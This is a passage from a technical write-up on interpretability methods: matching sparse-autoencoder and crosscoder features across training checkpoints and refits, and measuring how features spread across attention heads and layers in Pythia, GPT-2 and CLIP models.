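More persistent features clearly have larger effects in Pythia-410M, but in Pythia-160M the intervals of the first two groups overlap. In Pythia-160M, ablating the 19 carriers with unclear meanings, many of which respond to fragments of characters or formatting, raised the loss by 0.91, while ablating the other 32 raised it by only 0.001. A persistent feature can therefore affect the loss without being useful in an explanation.

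The study covers only frequent features, because a feature had to fire on at least 0.5% of tokens to count as alive. The stable features that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2 fired on an average of 0.44%. The study also trained its dictionaries very briefly, on 256,000 activations (4,000 batches of 64), about a fortieth of the 10 million tokens at the low end of Gerasimov's sweep. Stecher and colleagues ran robustness checks with a larger training budget and with independent initialisations, which are the right checks for this concern.

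At step 1,000, the carriers' firing patterns already correlated strongly with their final patterns, but their decoder directions were nearly unrelated to their final directions. Part of this contrast comes from the design, because Stecher and colleagues selected carriers whose firing patterns were similar at successive checkpoints. Each checkpoint also has its own dictionary, so some of the difference in directions is noise from refitting. But Xu and colleagues, using a different method, also found that directions drifted after meanings had settled. Both results suggest matching features across model checkpoints by when they fire, and using decoder similarity only to compare refits at a single checkpoint.

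### Refits at the same checkpoint as a control

Suppose 60% of the features in a dictionary fitted at step 10,000 have a match in a dictionary fitted at step 40,000. It would be wrong to conclude that the transformer lost the other 40%. Two refits at step 40,000 may themselves share only 75% of their features, even though the transformer is identical. The main control is therefore to measure agreement between refits at the same checkpoint, with the same matching rule and independent random starts, and divide:

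$$\text{persistence} \approx \frac{\text{match rate between checkpoints}}{\text{match rate between refits at one checkpoint}} = \frac{0.60}{0.75} = 0.80.$$

About 80% of the features persisted, and half of the apparent loss came from refitting. It is best to measure the same-checkpoint rate at both the earlier and later checkpoints, because dictionaries may be less stable early in training. For example, Gerasimov's randomly initialised GPT-2 had few stable features. The 80% ratio also gives more weight to features that refit reliably. If unreliable features are also more likely to disappear from the transformer, the true persistence is below 80%.

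Testing the consistency of individual features requires several dictionary refits at each checkpoint. The next table shows how to interpret four possible results for a feature from an anchor dictionary fitted at the earlier checkpoint.

| Refits at the earlier checkpoint | Refits at the later checkpoint | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | The feature persisted |
| 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | The transformer changed: it lost, split or altered the feature |
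| 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | The dictionary finds the feature unreliably, with no sign of change in the transformer |
| 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | The feature was weak at first and formed later |

With only one dictionary per checkpoint, the middle two cases look the same whenever the later dictionary lacks a match. Fitting several dictionaries per checkpoint helps separate them but multiplies the compute by the number of refits, so it is better to fit several times at three or four checkpoints than once at 20.

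### How chains lose features

Matching only neighbouring checkpoints and linking the results into chains makes refit noise accumulate. If each step retains 75% of features, independently of the steps before, ten steps retain

$$0.75^{10} \approx 0.056,$$

or 5.6%. This would happen even if all eleven checkpoints were copies of the same transformer.

Feature losses are unlikely to be independent from one step to the next. If the same three quarters of the features matched every time and the rest never did, 75% would survive all ten steps. The GPT-2 results lie between this case and independence, since most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. But even a feature with a 95% chance of matching at each step has only about a 60% chance of surviving all ten.

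Chains also exaggerate differences between groups of features. Stecher and colleagues ranked the features of Pythia-160M at step 1,000 by how widely they fired. In the top quarter, 43% survived to the final checkpoint, compared with 0.6% in the bottom quarter, a 72-fold difference. Those chains had five steps, so average retention per step was about 84% and 36%, only a 2.3-fold difference. Some of that difference could arise if narrow features are harder to refit, and same-checkpoint match rates for the two groups would show how much.

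The opposite error occurs when an unbroken chain slides from one feature to another. If two consecutive links each have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the chain's ends could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. We should therefore also match the anchor's features directly to every checkpoint, and treat a chain as intact only if its two ends resemble each other. Allowing a chain to skip a checkpoint prevents one bad fit from breaking it.

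### What crosscoders found over pretraining

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using a middle layer of each. The crosscoders matched SAEs trained separately on each checkpoint in sparsity and explained variance. Some features were present at random initialisation, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly decayed. Most others began to form around step 1,000.

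Ge and colleagues used simple rules to pick out features whose roles depend on attention. Features that respond to the previous token appeared first, around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features appeared later, mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order makes sense because induction heads depend on information about which token came before each earlier one. But the crosscoders describe the combined result of many layers, so they don't show which heads produced the features.

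In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) compared only two or three checkpoints at a time, in versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM with about a billion parameters. They chose checkpoints where accuracy on grammar tests or the similarity of activations changed sharply, plus the final one. The Pythia checkpoints were taken after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens. Accuracy on the English tests rose from about 50%, which is chance, at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion. Each crosscoder had 16,384 features and trained on 400 million tokens. Replacing the activations with the crosscoders' reconstructions usually raised the loss by less than 0.2 across three random seeds.

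The relative decoder norm shows where a feature is present but not whether it helps with a task. Bayazit and colleagues therefore estimate how much setting feature $i$ to zero would hurt the model's preference for the correct answer at checkpoint $c$. Calling this effect $E_i^c$, they compute each checkpoint's share:

$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i^c = \frac{|E_i^c|}{\sum_{c'} |E_i^{c'}|}.$$

One Pythia feature for plural nouns that refer to people had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. Another, for the word piece "man", had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46. The model may have stopped relying on the "man" feature and returned to it later, or the crosscoder may have used a different feature for the same pattern at 4 billion tokens, so a share that falls and recovers like this needs checking.

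He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, applied a crosscoder to the weights of the unembedding matrix, or readout, which turns the model's last hidden state into a score for each possible next token. Because they used weights, they needed no text sample. One dictionary described every token's row of this matrix at 32 checkpoints, for three Pythia models and OLMo-2-7B. It explained 81% to 92% of the variance, and for Pythia-160M it did nearly as well on checkpoints left out of the fit. The Pythia readouts changed most between steps 512 and 1,600, about 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training.

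Changes in the readout during training can distort causal tests of features at early checkpoints. After "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 assigns a higher probability to "is" than to "are". When He, Shen and colleagues decoded the same hidden state with the readout from the final checkpoint, "are" had the higher probability. The hidden state already contained the information needed to choose the correct verb, but the readout at step 1,000 couldn't yet decode it. Ablating an attention feature at such a checkpoint might therefore barely change the predictions, even if the head already writes useful information. Decoding the hidden states with both readouts, before and after the ablation, would show whether this had happened.

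### Features that only seem exclusive to one checkpoint

A crosscoder's training loss can push a feature's decoder norm to zero for a checkpoint that has the feature, so a zero norm doesn't prove that the feature is absent. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways this happens with an L1 penalty. The paper compares the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B rather than pretraining checkpoints, but its argument applies to any pair of models.

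In complete shrinkage, the sparsity penalty removes a weak contribution entirely. Suppose a feature contributes 0.2 at an early checkpoint and 1 at a late one, and the penalty reduces each contribution by 0.2, as in the single-feature calculation for SAEs. The decoder norms become 0 and 0.8, so the late checkpoint's relative decoder norm is 0.8/(0 + 0.8) = 1 instead of 1/(0.2 + 1) ≈ 0.83. Over a series of checkpoints, this makes features seem to emerge later and more suddenly than they did.

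In latent decoupling, the crosscoder divides a shared feature into two exclusive ones that fire on the same tokens. With an L1 penalty, the shared feature costs

$$f_i\,\big(\lVert d_i^{1} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{2} \rVert\big),$$

and two exclusive features with the same activations cost $f_i \lVert d_i^1 \rVert$ and $f_i \lVert d_i^2 \rVert$. The totals are equal, so the penalty gives no reason to prefer the shared feature. BatchTopK does, because two features use up two of the limited number of active places. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one for each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

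To detect these artefacts, they scale the supposedly missing feature to fit the other model's activations as well as possible. For a feature that seems exclusive to the late checkpoint, with decoder direction $d_i$ there, the best scale for the early activations $x^{\text{early}}$ is

$$\beta_i^{\text{early}} = \frac{\sum_x f_i(x)\; d_i \cdot x^{\text{early}}}{\sum_x f_i(x)^2\, \lVert d_i \rVert^2}.$$

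Dividing by the same quantity for the late activations gives a ratio near 0 if the feature is exclusive and near 1 if both checkpoints have it equally. Computing the ratio separately for the early reconstruction and its error helps explain why a feature falsely looks exclusive. A high ratio for the error suggests shrinkage, while a high ratio for the reconstruction means that other features carry the same information. Many of the 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat model in the L1 crosscoder failed this check, but using BatchTopK almost eliminated the problem.

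The check needs adapting before we use it on pretraining, because it measures the feature along its late direction. That is reasonable when comparing a base and a chat model, but at early checkpoints the same feature may have a different direction. A rotated feature would get a ratio near 0 and be wrongly classed as exclusive. It is safer to train a linear classifier to predict from the early activations when the feature fires, as Ge and colleagues did to check that decoder norms track a feature's strength. The classifier needs a baseline that uses only the current token, because a feature that always fires on one word is predictable at any checkpoint.

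These artefacts affect the studies to different degrees. Bayazit and colleagues report an L1-type loss, so both artefacts could affect their checkpoint-specific features. RelIE doesn't rule them out, because a feature whose decoder has shrunk to zero also has no measurable effect. Ge and colleagues use a penalty that levels off for large contributions, so it shrinks established features less but can still suppress a feature that is just starting to form.

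### Rotation and the spacing of checkpoints

Ge and colleagues found that most features had nearly unrelated directions before and after about step 1,000. The features then rotated slowly, and their final directions still resembled those from just after step 1,000. A fixed dictionary or decoder matching can therefore work across checkpoints after that step, but will mostly fail between earlier checkpoints and later ones.

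Direct matching can also fail when a feature rotates slowly. If a feature turns by 10 degrees between neighbouring checkpoints, always in the same direction, each neighbouring pair still matches, with a similarity of 0.98. After five steps the feature has turned by 50 degrees, and its similarity to the original is 0.64, below the 0.7 threshold for a direct match. Comparing when the feature fires at the first and last checkpoints then shows whether it is still the same feature.

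Dictionaries of head outputs are also harder to compare across checkpoints because the coordinates of a head's output are arbitrary and can rotate during training. Decoder directions fitted to $z_t$ at two checkpoints could therefore differ even if the head writes the same thing to the residual stream. Mapping each direction through its own checkpoint's output projection fixes this, but the residual stream also changes during training. Comparing features' firing patterns on the same texts avoids both problems.

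Researchers rarely control which checkpoints exist. Xu and colleagues list 154 public checkpoints for each Pythia model and 609 for each of Stanford's replications of GPT-2, but none for Llama 3, Gemma 2 or Qwen 3. Pythia's checkpoints are at step 0, at powers of two up to 512, and then at every thousandth step. Only those at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000 cover the period when directions and readouts change most, so researchers cannot precisely date a change within that period with any method.

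Within those limits, checkpoints should be close together early in training and further apart later. Bayazit and colleagues chose a few checkpoints based on shifts in task accuracy and activations. This is efficient for studying that task but gives little detail about features that change between those checkpoints. A simple way to test the spacing is to repeat the analysis with every second checkpoint. If many features seem to vanish at the wider spacing, the original series was tracking gradual changes, and its spacing may also be too wide in places.

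In one of the GPT-2 replications, Xu and colleagues found that nearly all activations briefly pointed in the same direction early in training. A large shared offset like this makes unrelated features look similar. Computing the average similarity between randomly chosen activations at each checkpoint shows whether they share such an offset.

### Query-key directions over training

Refitting adds no noise to the singular vectors of a head's query-key matrix, so any difference between checkpoints comes from the transformer. In Franco and colleagues' toy model, singular vectors and features both moved during training, and the feature pairs with the strongest effect on attention aligned first. They also report that sparse decompositions, in which a few singular vectors account for a head's attention, emerge in Pythia heads as the theory predicts.

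To test a head, we can run the same prompts through each checkpoint and count how many singular vectors it takes to explain why the head prefers the attended token. We repeat the count with randomly rotated vectors as a baseline. If the count falls over training while the baseline stays high, the head has become organised around a few directions. If the count then stays low, that organisation has persisted.

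Following a single singular vector is less reliable when two singular values are close. Suppose a head's query-key matrix, restricted to two directions, changes from the first of these matrices to the second:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.98 \end{pmatrix} \longrightarrow \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.02 \\ 0.02 & 0.98 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The entries change by at most 0.02, but the singular vectors rotate by 32 degrees. If the second singular value had been 0.5, the same change would have rotated them by about 2 degrees. When singular values are close, comparing the plane that the two vectors span is safer than comparing the vectors individually.

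### Features that form late

A feature's absence from early checkpoints is no reason to reject it, since some abilities take most of training to appear. In attention heads, induction features that form at step 50,000 are an example. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features and found that more complex ones tended to reach full strength later. The correlation was only 0.31, so the time a feature forms is a weak predictor of its complexity.

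Counting checkpoints can unintentionally penalise features that form late. Ge and colleagues define a feature's lifetime as the number of checkpoints at which its decoder norm exceeds 0.3, but 20 of their 32 checkpoints come before step 10,000. A feature that forms at step 1,000 and lasts until the end is present at 21 checkpoints, or 66%. One that forms at step 14,000 and also lasts until the end is present at only 12, or 38%, although it exists for 90% of training.

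A fairer measure is how often the feature is present from the checkpoint where it first appears onward. A feature that forms at step 80,000 and reappears in most refits at steps 100,000, 120,000 and 143,000 has persisted well. If a feature is present only at the last checkpoint, its persistence is unknown, and the decision has to be based on refits at that checkpoint.

A feature that appears early in training isn't necessarily a good one either. About a third of Stecher's persistent carriers were already weakly active at step 0, before the transformer had learned anything, and many of the single-token features in SAE-Track also existed from the start. Such features may reflect the identity of the input tokens more than anything the attention heads learned. A useful test for them is whether their activations or their effects on the model changed after training began.

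## Measuring spread across heads and layers

Refits and checkpoints show how reliably a feature reappears, but not where in the transformer it comes from. We can locate its source by measuring how much each head in its layer contributes to it and whether other layers also write it. This spread is a weaker basis for selection than reappearance, but it shows which heads an explanation has to cover.

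### Three ways to assign a feature to heads

In a dictionary of concatenated head outputs, each decoder direction has one slice per head, $d_i = [d_i^1, \dots, d_i^H]$. Kissane and colleagues define a head's share of a feature as the length of its slice divided by the total length of all slices:

$$s_i^h = \frac{\lVert d_i^h \rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{H} \lVert d_i^j \rVert}.$$

The alternative is to square the lengths. Each decoder direction has length one, so the squared lengths $\lVert d_i^h \rVert^2$ already add up to one. They also fit the training loss better, because it measures squared error.

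Decoder weights show what a feature writes, not which heads make it fire. For that, Kissane and colleagues use direct feature attribution, which splits the encoder direction $w_i$ into slices in the same way. Leaving out bias terms, the activation before the ReLU is a sum over heads, and each head's part is a sum over the tokens it attends to:

$$w_i \cdot z_t = \sum_{h} w_i^h \cdot z_t^h = \sum_{h} \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}^h \,(w_i^h \cdot v_s^h).$$

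We can compute each head's share by averaging its term over the tokens where the feature fires and dividing by the total. A head that contributes the same amount at every token doesn't help determine when the feature fires, so it is best to subtract each head's mean contribution first. Contributions can also be negative. Shares of 1.2 and −0.2 still add up to one, but they are not fractions of a whole, so negative contributions need to be reported separately.

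The third method is ablation. Setting a head's output to zero changes the feature's activation before the ReLU by exactly the amount that direct feature attribution assigns to that head, so measuring the activation again adds little. A more informative test removes only head $h$'s part of what the feature writes, $f_i d_i^h$, and measures the resulting change in the model's loss, $E_i^h$. The head's causal share is then $|E_i^h| / \sum_j |E_i^j|$. The effects of removing each head's part separately may not add up to the effect of removing the whole feature. The method also needs a separate run of the model for every head of every feature, so it is practical only for a shortlist of features.

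A head's three shares can differ. If a head has a large decoder slice and little attribution, its output contains the feature's direction when the feature fires, but other heads largely determine when it fires.

### Counting the heads

Two numbers summarise a set of shares $s_1, \dots, s_H$. The effective number of heads, also called the participation ratio, is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_h s_h^2}.$$

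Two numbers measure spread across heads. The first is 1 if a single head has the entire total and $H$ if all $H$ heads have equal shares. The second is the smallest number of heads whose shares add up to at least 90% of the total.

Suppose a feature has squared slice lengths of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 in three heads and zero in the others. The table shows both summaries, with and without squaring.

| Shares based on | Head A | Head B | Head C | Effective heads | Heads needed for 90% |
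|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared lengths | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.65 | 2 |
| Unsquared lengths | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 2.36 | 3 |

The feature looks more widely spread under Kissane's formula because leaving out the squares gives more weight to small slices. The gap grows when the direction contains noise. Suppose a feature comes from one head, but a quarter of its squared length is noise spread evenly over all 12 heads of the layer. It has 1.7 effective heads with squared lengths and 6.1 with unsquared ones. The 90% count is eight even with squared lengths, because the main head holds 77% and it takes seven more heads to reach 90%. The effective number based on squared lengths is therefore the safer default, and any published count should come with its formula.

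### The baseline for spread

A random direction spreads its squared length almost evenly. With $H$ heads of $d_h$ dimensions each, the expected sum of squared shares is $(d_h + 2)/(H d_h + 2)$. For 12 heads of 64 dimensions, this gives

$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{12 \times 64 + 2}{64 + 2} = \frac{770}{66} \approx 11.7.$$

A direction with no learned structure usually has a 90% count of 11. A feature with 11 or 12 effective heads is just as spread out, so wide spread alone is not evidence that the heads compute something together.

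Concentration can also arise by chance if some heads have much larger outputs than others. If one head's output has ten times the variance of each of the other 11, a random direction drawn from the covariance of the activations has only about four effective heads. As with cosine similarity, the baseline should use random directions that match the covariance of the activations.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, trained dictionaries on the concatenated head outputs of vision transformers from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The features were spread across heads almost as widely as in the random baseline. The strongest head held only 10% to 14% of a feature's weight energy (presumably its squared weights), compared with a chance level of 6% to 8%.

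Those chance levels match one divided by the number of heads, which is 1/16 (about 6%) for the larger model and 1/12 (about 8%) for the smaller one. But the strongest head in a random direction holds more than this average share, about 8% with 16 heads of 80 dimensions and about 11% with 12 heads of 64 dimensions. The features were therefore even closer to random than the comparison with those chance levels suggests.

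Liu and colleagues conclude that assigning such features to heads makes little sense, so they give each head its own encoder, and every feature reads from only one head. This version is somewhat less accurate. In the smaller model, it left 8.8% to 12.0% of the variance unexplained, compared with 6.8% to 9.4% for the version that reads all heads together. Like any per-head dictionary, it also can't show how heads work together.

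### How many heads real features use

The best counts of how many heads a unit spans in a language model come from Lorsa, the sparse replacement for attention layers. He et al. expressed the output of each Lorsa unit in Pythia-160M as a weighted sum of the original heads' outputs, averaged the weights over more than a million tokens, and counted how many heads it took to exceed 90% of the total weight. About half of the units needed one head, about a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three, and the remaining eighth needed more than three. The counts showed no clear trend across layers.

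The paper's main text gives the share of units spread over several heads as about 25%, but the appendix it cites gives about half. The lower figure would fit a count of units that need at least three heads, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The 90% cut-off is also strict. A unit that gets 89% of its output from one head counts as using two, although it has only 1.24 effective heads if the second supplies the rest.

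Lorsa's design may favour concentration. Each unit has only one attention pattern, so it can reproduce a single head more easily than a mixture of heads that attend to different tokens. SAE features don't have this restriction. This may partly explain why Lorsa units look so much more concentrated than the CLIP features, though the two studies also differ in model, data and measure.

A head's share of one feature can differ greatly from its importance for a whole task. The Lorsa unit that predicts "you" by induction is split almost equally between heads 5.0 and 5.7. He et al. also measured each head's effect on induction in general with path patching, which changes a head's output and lets the change spread only along chosen routes through the model. Head 5.0 scored 4.00 and head 5.7 only 0.62, so ranking heads by their overall effect on induction would have understated head 5.7's role in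 this unit.

### Does the division into heads matter?

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) compared real heads with random groups of dimensions in ViT-B, an image classifier with 12 heads per layer. For each image, they used gradients to estimate how much each dimension of the concatenated head outputs contributed to the predicted class, then summed the contributions within each head.

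To measure how unevenly the contributions were distributed across heads, they used the Hoyer sparsity index, which is 0 when all totals are equal and 1 when one head has everything. It carries the same information as the effective number of heads, if we compute the shares from the absolute values of the totals:

$$\text{Hoyer} = \frac{\sqrt{H} - \sqrt{N_{\text{eff}}}}{\sqrt{H} - 1}.$$

Melander and colleagues then repeated the calculation after dividing the same dimensions into 12 random groups. Real heads scored slightly higher than random groups, but the difference was well within the variation between images. Individual dimensions had much sparser contributions than heads did. They conclude that heads are only minimally specialised, both in what they represent and in what they cause.

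This result describes each head's total output, so it doesn't rule out features produced by a single head. Suppose 120 features contribute equally to a prediction, and each of the 12 heads produces ten of them alone. Every feature has one effective head, but the heads' totals are equal, and random groups would look almost the same.

We can apply the same control to individual features by randomly reassigning the 768 coordinates of the decoder directions to 12 groups of 64. A feature that lies entirely in one head would go from 1 effective head to about 8 effective groups, while a random direction would stay near 11.7. If regrouping hardly changes these counts across a whole dictionary, its features are largely unrelated to the boundaries between heads.

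### Attention superposition

Attention superposition is the hypothesis that heads share features. Under this hypothesis, an attention layer performs more distinct operations than it has heads. A head can take part in several operations, each of which can be spread over several heads. Attention superposition is analogous to the superposition of features in neurons.

Some of the evidence He and colleagues list for attention superposition concerns only heads with several roles. For example, successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", also complete acronyms and copy earlier text. This doesn't show that any of these operations involves a second head. More direct evidence comes from SAE features with large contributions from several heads, and from the Lorsa counts. He and colleagues also cite other researchers' toy model, in which five known operations share two heads.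 It shows that attention superposition is possible, but not how common it is in language models.

Two heads together could compute something that neither can compute alone. For example, suppose a feature should fire only if token X appeared earlier. Head A gives half its attention to X and half to a distractor Y, because its queries and keys don't distinguish between them. Head B has the same problem with X and another distractor, Z. X, Y and Z each carry the feature's direction with strength 1. If all three are present, the heads together contribute 1 from X and 0.5 from each distractor.

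Now suppose the text contains only one of the three, and the other half of each head's attention goes to a token that contributes nothing. X contributes 0.5 through each head, for a total of 1, while Y or Z contributes only 0.5. With a threshold of 0.6, the feature fires for X but not for Y or Z. Neither head's attention pattern explains this on its own, which is why He and colleagues warn that individual patterns can mislead when several heads share a computation.

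Ablation can distinguish this kind of cooperation from redundancy. In the example, removing either head switches the feature off. If each head instead contributed 1 from X, the feature would stay on when one head was removed and switch off only when both were. The two heads have equal shares in both cases, and the feature has two effective heads. We therefore need to ablate the heads separately and together before describing a spread-out feature as a joint computation.

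### Other reasons for spread

Heads differ in how strongly they write to the residual stream. Suppose a feature has equally long slices in two heads, but the output projection shrinks the second slice threefold. The feature has two effective heads before the projection but only 1.22 after it, because the squared lengths of the projected slices are in the ratio 9 to 1. The projected slices $d_i^h W_O^h$ are therefore better for studying what reaches the rest of the model.

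Projected slices can also cancel. Suppose head A writes a vector $u$ and head B writes $-0.9u$ whenever the feature fires. Their squared lengths give 1.98 effective heads, which looks like an equal partnership, but the net result is only $0.1u$. We can detect this by comparing each projected slice with the feature's total output $r_i = \sum_h d_i^h W_O^h$:

$$c_i^h = \frac{(d_i^h W_O^h) \cdot r_i}{\lVert r_i \rVert^2}.$$

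These signed shares always add up to one. Here they are 10 and −9, so the heads mostly work against each other.

When heads have similar outputs, the data may not determine how to divide a feature between them. Suppose two heads write the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0.9, 0.44)$, which have a cosine similarity of 0.9. Expressing the target $(1, 0.1)$ as a weighted sum of the two gives weights of 0.79 and 0.23. For the target $(1, -0.1)$, the weights are 1.21 and −0.23. Turning the target by about 11 degrees therefore changes the second head's weight from positive to negative. The Lorsa counts depend on weights of this kind, so some of the units that seem to use several heads may only reflect overlap between the heads' outputs.

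Correlation doesn't explain every case of spread. Liu and colleagues found that the outputs of different heads become nearly uncorrelated in the last fifth of CLIP's layers, where they trained their dictionaries. Yet the features that read from all heads were mixed at close to chance level. The mixing could reflect real cooperation, or the SAE could be merging unrelated patterns from different heads. Liu and colleagues prefer the second explanation, but their theoretical argument for it assumes that different heads handle different mechanisms.

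In grouped-query attention, which Llama-3.1-8B uses, several heads share keys and values and differ only in their queries. If these heads attend to similar tokens, their outputs will be similar, and a direction in the shared values can appear in all of them. A feature spread evenly over four heads of one group has four effective heads but only one source of values. In these models, we should also add up the shares within each group and count groups.

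A feature can depend on different heads at different tokens. Suppose a feature fires on 100 tokens, and head A alone produces it on 50 of them and head B alone on the other 50. Computing the effective number of heads from the average attribution gives two, although only one head is involved at any token. Computing the effective number at each token and then averaging gives the correct answer of one.

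Finally, some spread is noise from fitting the dictionary. If the noise differs between refits, averaging the matched decoder directions reduces it. In the earlier example, where noise made up a quarter of the squared length, averaging ten refits with independent noise would cut that share to about 3%. If a feature is still spread across several heads after averaging, fitting noise is unlikely to be the cause.

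### Features carried forward and features written again

A dictionary of the residual stream often contains nearly the same feature at several layers in a row. A single layer may have computed it, because a direction written at layer 3, for example, stays in the stream until a later layer changes it.

To find out which layers write a feature, we can follow its component along a fixed unit direction $u$:

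$$x_t^{\ell+1} \cdot u = x_t^{\ell} \cdot u + o_t^{\ell} \cdot u + m_t^{\ell} \cdot u,$$

where $x_t^\ell$ is the residual stream entering layer $\ell$, $o_t^\ell$ is the attention output and $m_t^\ell$ is the MLP output. If the component rises from 4.0 to 4.1, the layer has mostly carried the feature forward. If it rises from 4.0 to 7.0 and attention accounts for 2.5 of the increase, the attention heads have written the feature again. When the attention terms are all positive, dividing each by their sum gives layer shares, and the participation ratio turns these into an effective number of layers.

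Adjacent-layer matching looks for repeated writing without choosing a direction in advance:

1. Fit a dictionary to the attention output of each layer, or fit it to the concatenated head outputs and map the decoder directions through that layer's output projection.
2. For each feature, find the nearest decoder direction in the next layer's dictionary.
3. Compare the match rate with a random baseline and with the match rate between refits of the same layer.
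4. Check whether the matched features fire on the same tokens.

If the features match on all these points, both layers probably write the feature, because an attention output doesn't include what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream. A match between two residual-stream dictionaries is much weaker evidence, since we would expect it even if the second layer wrote nothing.

The second layer may write the feature only because it reads the first layer's copy. We can test this by ablating the first copy and measuring the activation of the second. Kissane and colleagues trace such links with recursive direct feature attribution. If we hold the attention patterns and normalisation fixed, an attention feature depends linearly on earlier attention features, so we can compute how much each one contributes. The method can't follow a contribution through an MLP layer, because MLPs are nonlinear,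 and it misses earlier features that influence where a later head attends.

The number of heads that write a feature can differ from the number that read it. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* measures how strongly heads read residual-stream features by multiplying each normalised decoder direction by the query and key matrices of every head in the next layer. A large result means the feature can strongly affect that head's queries or keys. This attention participation peaked in the middle layers of the Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models tested. Converting the results to head shares would show, for example, whether eight heads in the next layer read a feature that only one head wrote.

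Fitting a crosscoder across layers removes the need to match features between them, as it does for checkpoints. Each layer's share of a feature is its squared decoder norm divided by the sum of squared norms over all layers. The meaning of these shares depends on which activations the crosscoder is fitted to. Suppose attention layer 3 of 12 writes a feature to the residual stream and nothing changes it afterwards. A crosscoder fitted to the residual stream after each layer would give the feature equal norms from layer 3 to layer 12, or ten effective layers, while one fitted to the attention outputs would give it one effective layer.

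Layers with large activations dominate a crosscoder's loss, so the activations need rescaling before training. Sharing one activation across layers is a particular limitation for attention, because a head in layer 6 can copy a feature from one token to another. The feature is then active at different tokens in different layers, and a crosscoder can't represent both with one activation. As with checkpoints, an L1 penalty can remove weak contributions and make a feature seem to belong to fewer layers than it does.

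Some attention operations may be split across layers. He et al. call this cross-layer attention superposition and name it as a limitation of Lorsa, which replaces one layer at a time. They suggest that a cross-layer version might be feasible but do not estimate how common these split operations are.

### Coverage by a whole dictionary

A dictionary can cover every head even if each of its features uses only one head. The table compares three hypothetical dictionaries, each with 1,200 equally active features.

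| Dictionary | Effective heads per feature | Effective heads covered |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 12 heads has 100 features of its own | 1 | 12 |
| Every feature uses the same two heads equally | 2 | 2 |
| Every feature uses all 12 heads equally | 12 | 12 |

The first and third dictionaries have the same coverage, but their features have opposite spreads. To calculate coverage for a real dictionary, we can weight each feature's squared slice length by its mean squared activation:

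$$C^h = \frac{\sum_i \overline{f_i^2}\, \lVert d_i^h \rVert^2}{\sum_i \overline{f_i^2}}.$$

These values add up to one, so the participation ratio turns them into an effective number of covered heads.

Coverage shows how much of the dictionary's output goes to each head, but not how well the dictionary reconstructs that head. To measure reconstruction, we can compute the explained variance separately for each head. The overall explained variance can be high even when the dictionary misses a head entirely. Suppose head A holds 95% of the total variance and head B holds 5%. A dictionary that explains 95% of head A's variance and none of head B's has an overall explained variance of 0.90.

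Coverage of layers also matters because features differ by depth. In GPT-2 Small, Kissane and colleagues found mostly syntactic features in layers 0 to 3, such as those for single tokens or pairs of tokens. From layers 4 to 9, the features became increasingly complex and covered grammatical and semantic patterns. A dictionary for the first few layers could be highly stable and still miss most of the abstract features.

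Screening can reduce coverage. If a dictionary's unstable features come mainly from three heads, discarding them could leave those heads almost unexplained. Recomputing each head's explained variance with only the selected features can reveal this problem. A large drop means the selected features no longer describe what that head does.

### Do head rankings survive refitting?

Most of the evidence on whether head rankings are reproducible comes from the CLIP study. Liu and colleagues wanted to find the heads that make CLIP vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which a word written in an image misleads the model. For example, CLIP may classify a cat as a goose if "Goose" appears in the picture. One of their scores is the average similarity between the images that activate a feature. This score tends to be low for features that respond to text, because images with writing in them may have little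 else in common. Averaging this score over each head's features gives a ranking of the heads.

Training the dictionaries for the late layers of a small CLIP model, ViT-B/16, with three random seeds produced three head rankings with rank correlations of 0.989 or higher and the same set of selected heads. Recalculating the scores with different samples of images also changed the rankings little. The lowest correlation between two rankings of the same model was 0.90 with 1,000 images and 0.995 with 25,000.

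Similar head rankings don't show that the features themselves reappeared. Each head's score is an average over many features, so two dictionaries can rank the heads in the same order even if they share few individual features. Each feature belonged to one head by design, so there was no uncertainty about how to assign it. Rankings based on a dictionary of concatenated head outputs may be less reproducible.

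The results were less consistent for the vision components of three larger models that answer questions about images. Liu and colleagues trained each dictionary twice and compared the heads selected in four test settings. For Gemma-3, the two runs selected the same heads in two settings and differed by one head in one layer in the other two. For Qwen3-VL, they selected the same heads in three settings and differed by one head in the fourth.

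For InternVL3.5, the Jaccard overlap (the number of heads selected in both runs divided by the number selected in either) fell from 1.0 in the shallowest selected layer to 0.25 in the deepest. An overlap of 0.25 could mean, for instance, that one run selected two heads and the other three, with one in common. Two random selections of those sizes from 16 heads would share at least one head 35% of the time, so an overlap of 0.25 between such small sets is hardly distinguishable from chance.

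Switching off the selected heads also had no measurable effect on InternVL3.5's accuracy. Liu and colleagues suggest that this model has no localised group of heads to find. A small change in scores can move a head across the selection threshold, so the low overlap doesn't necessarily mean that the whole ranking was unstable.

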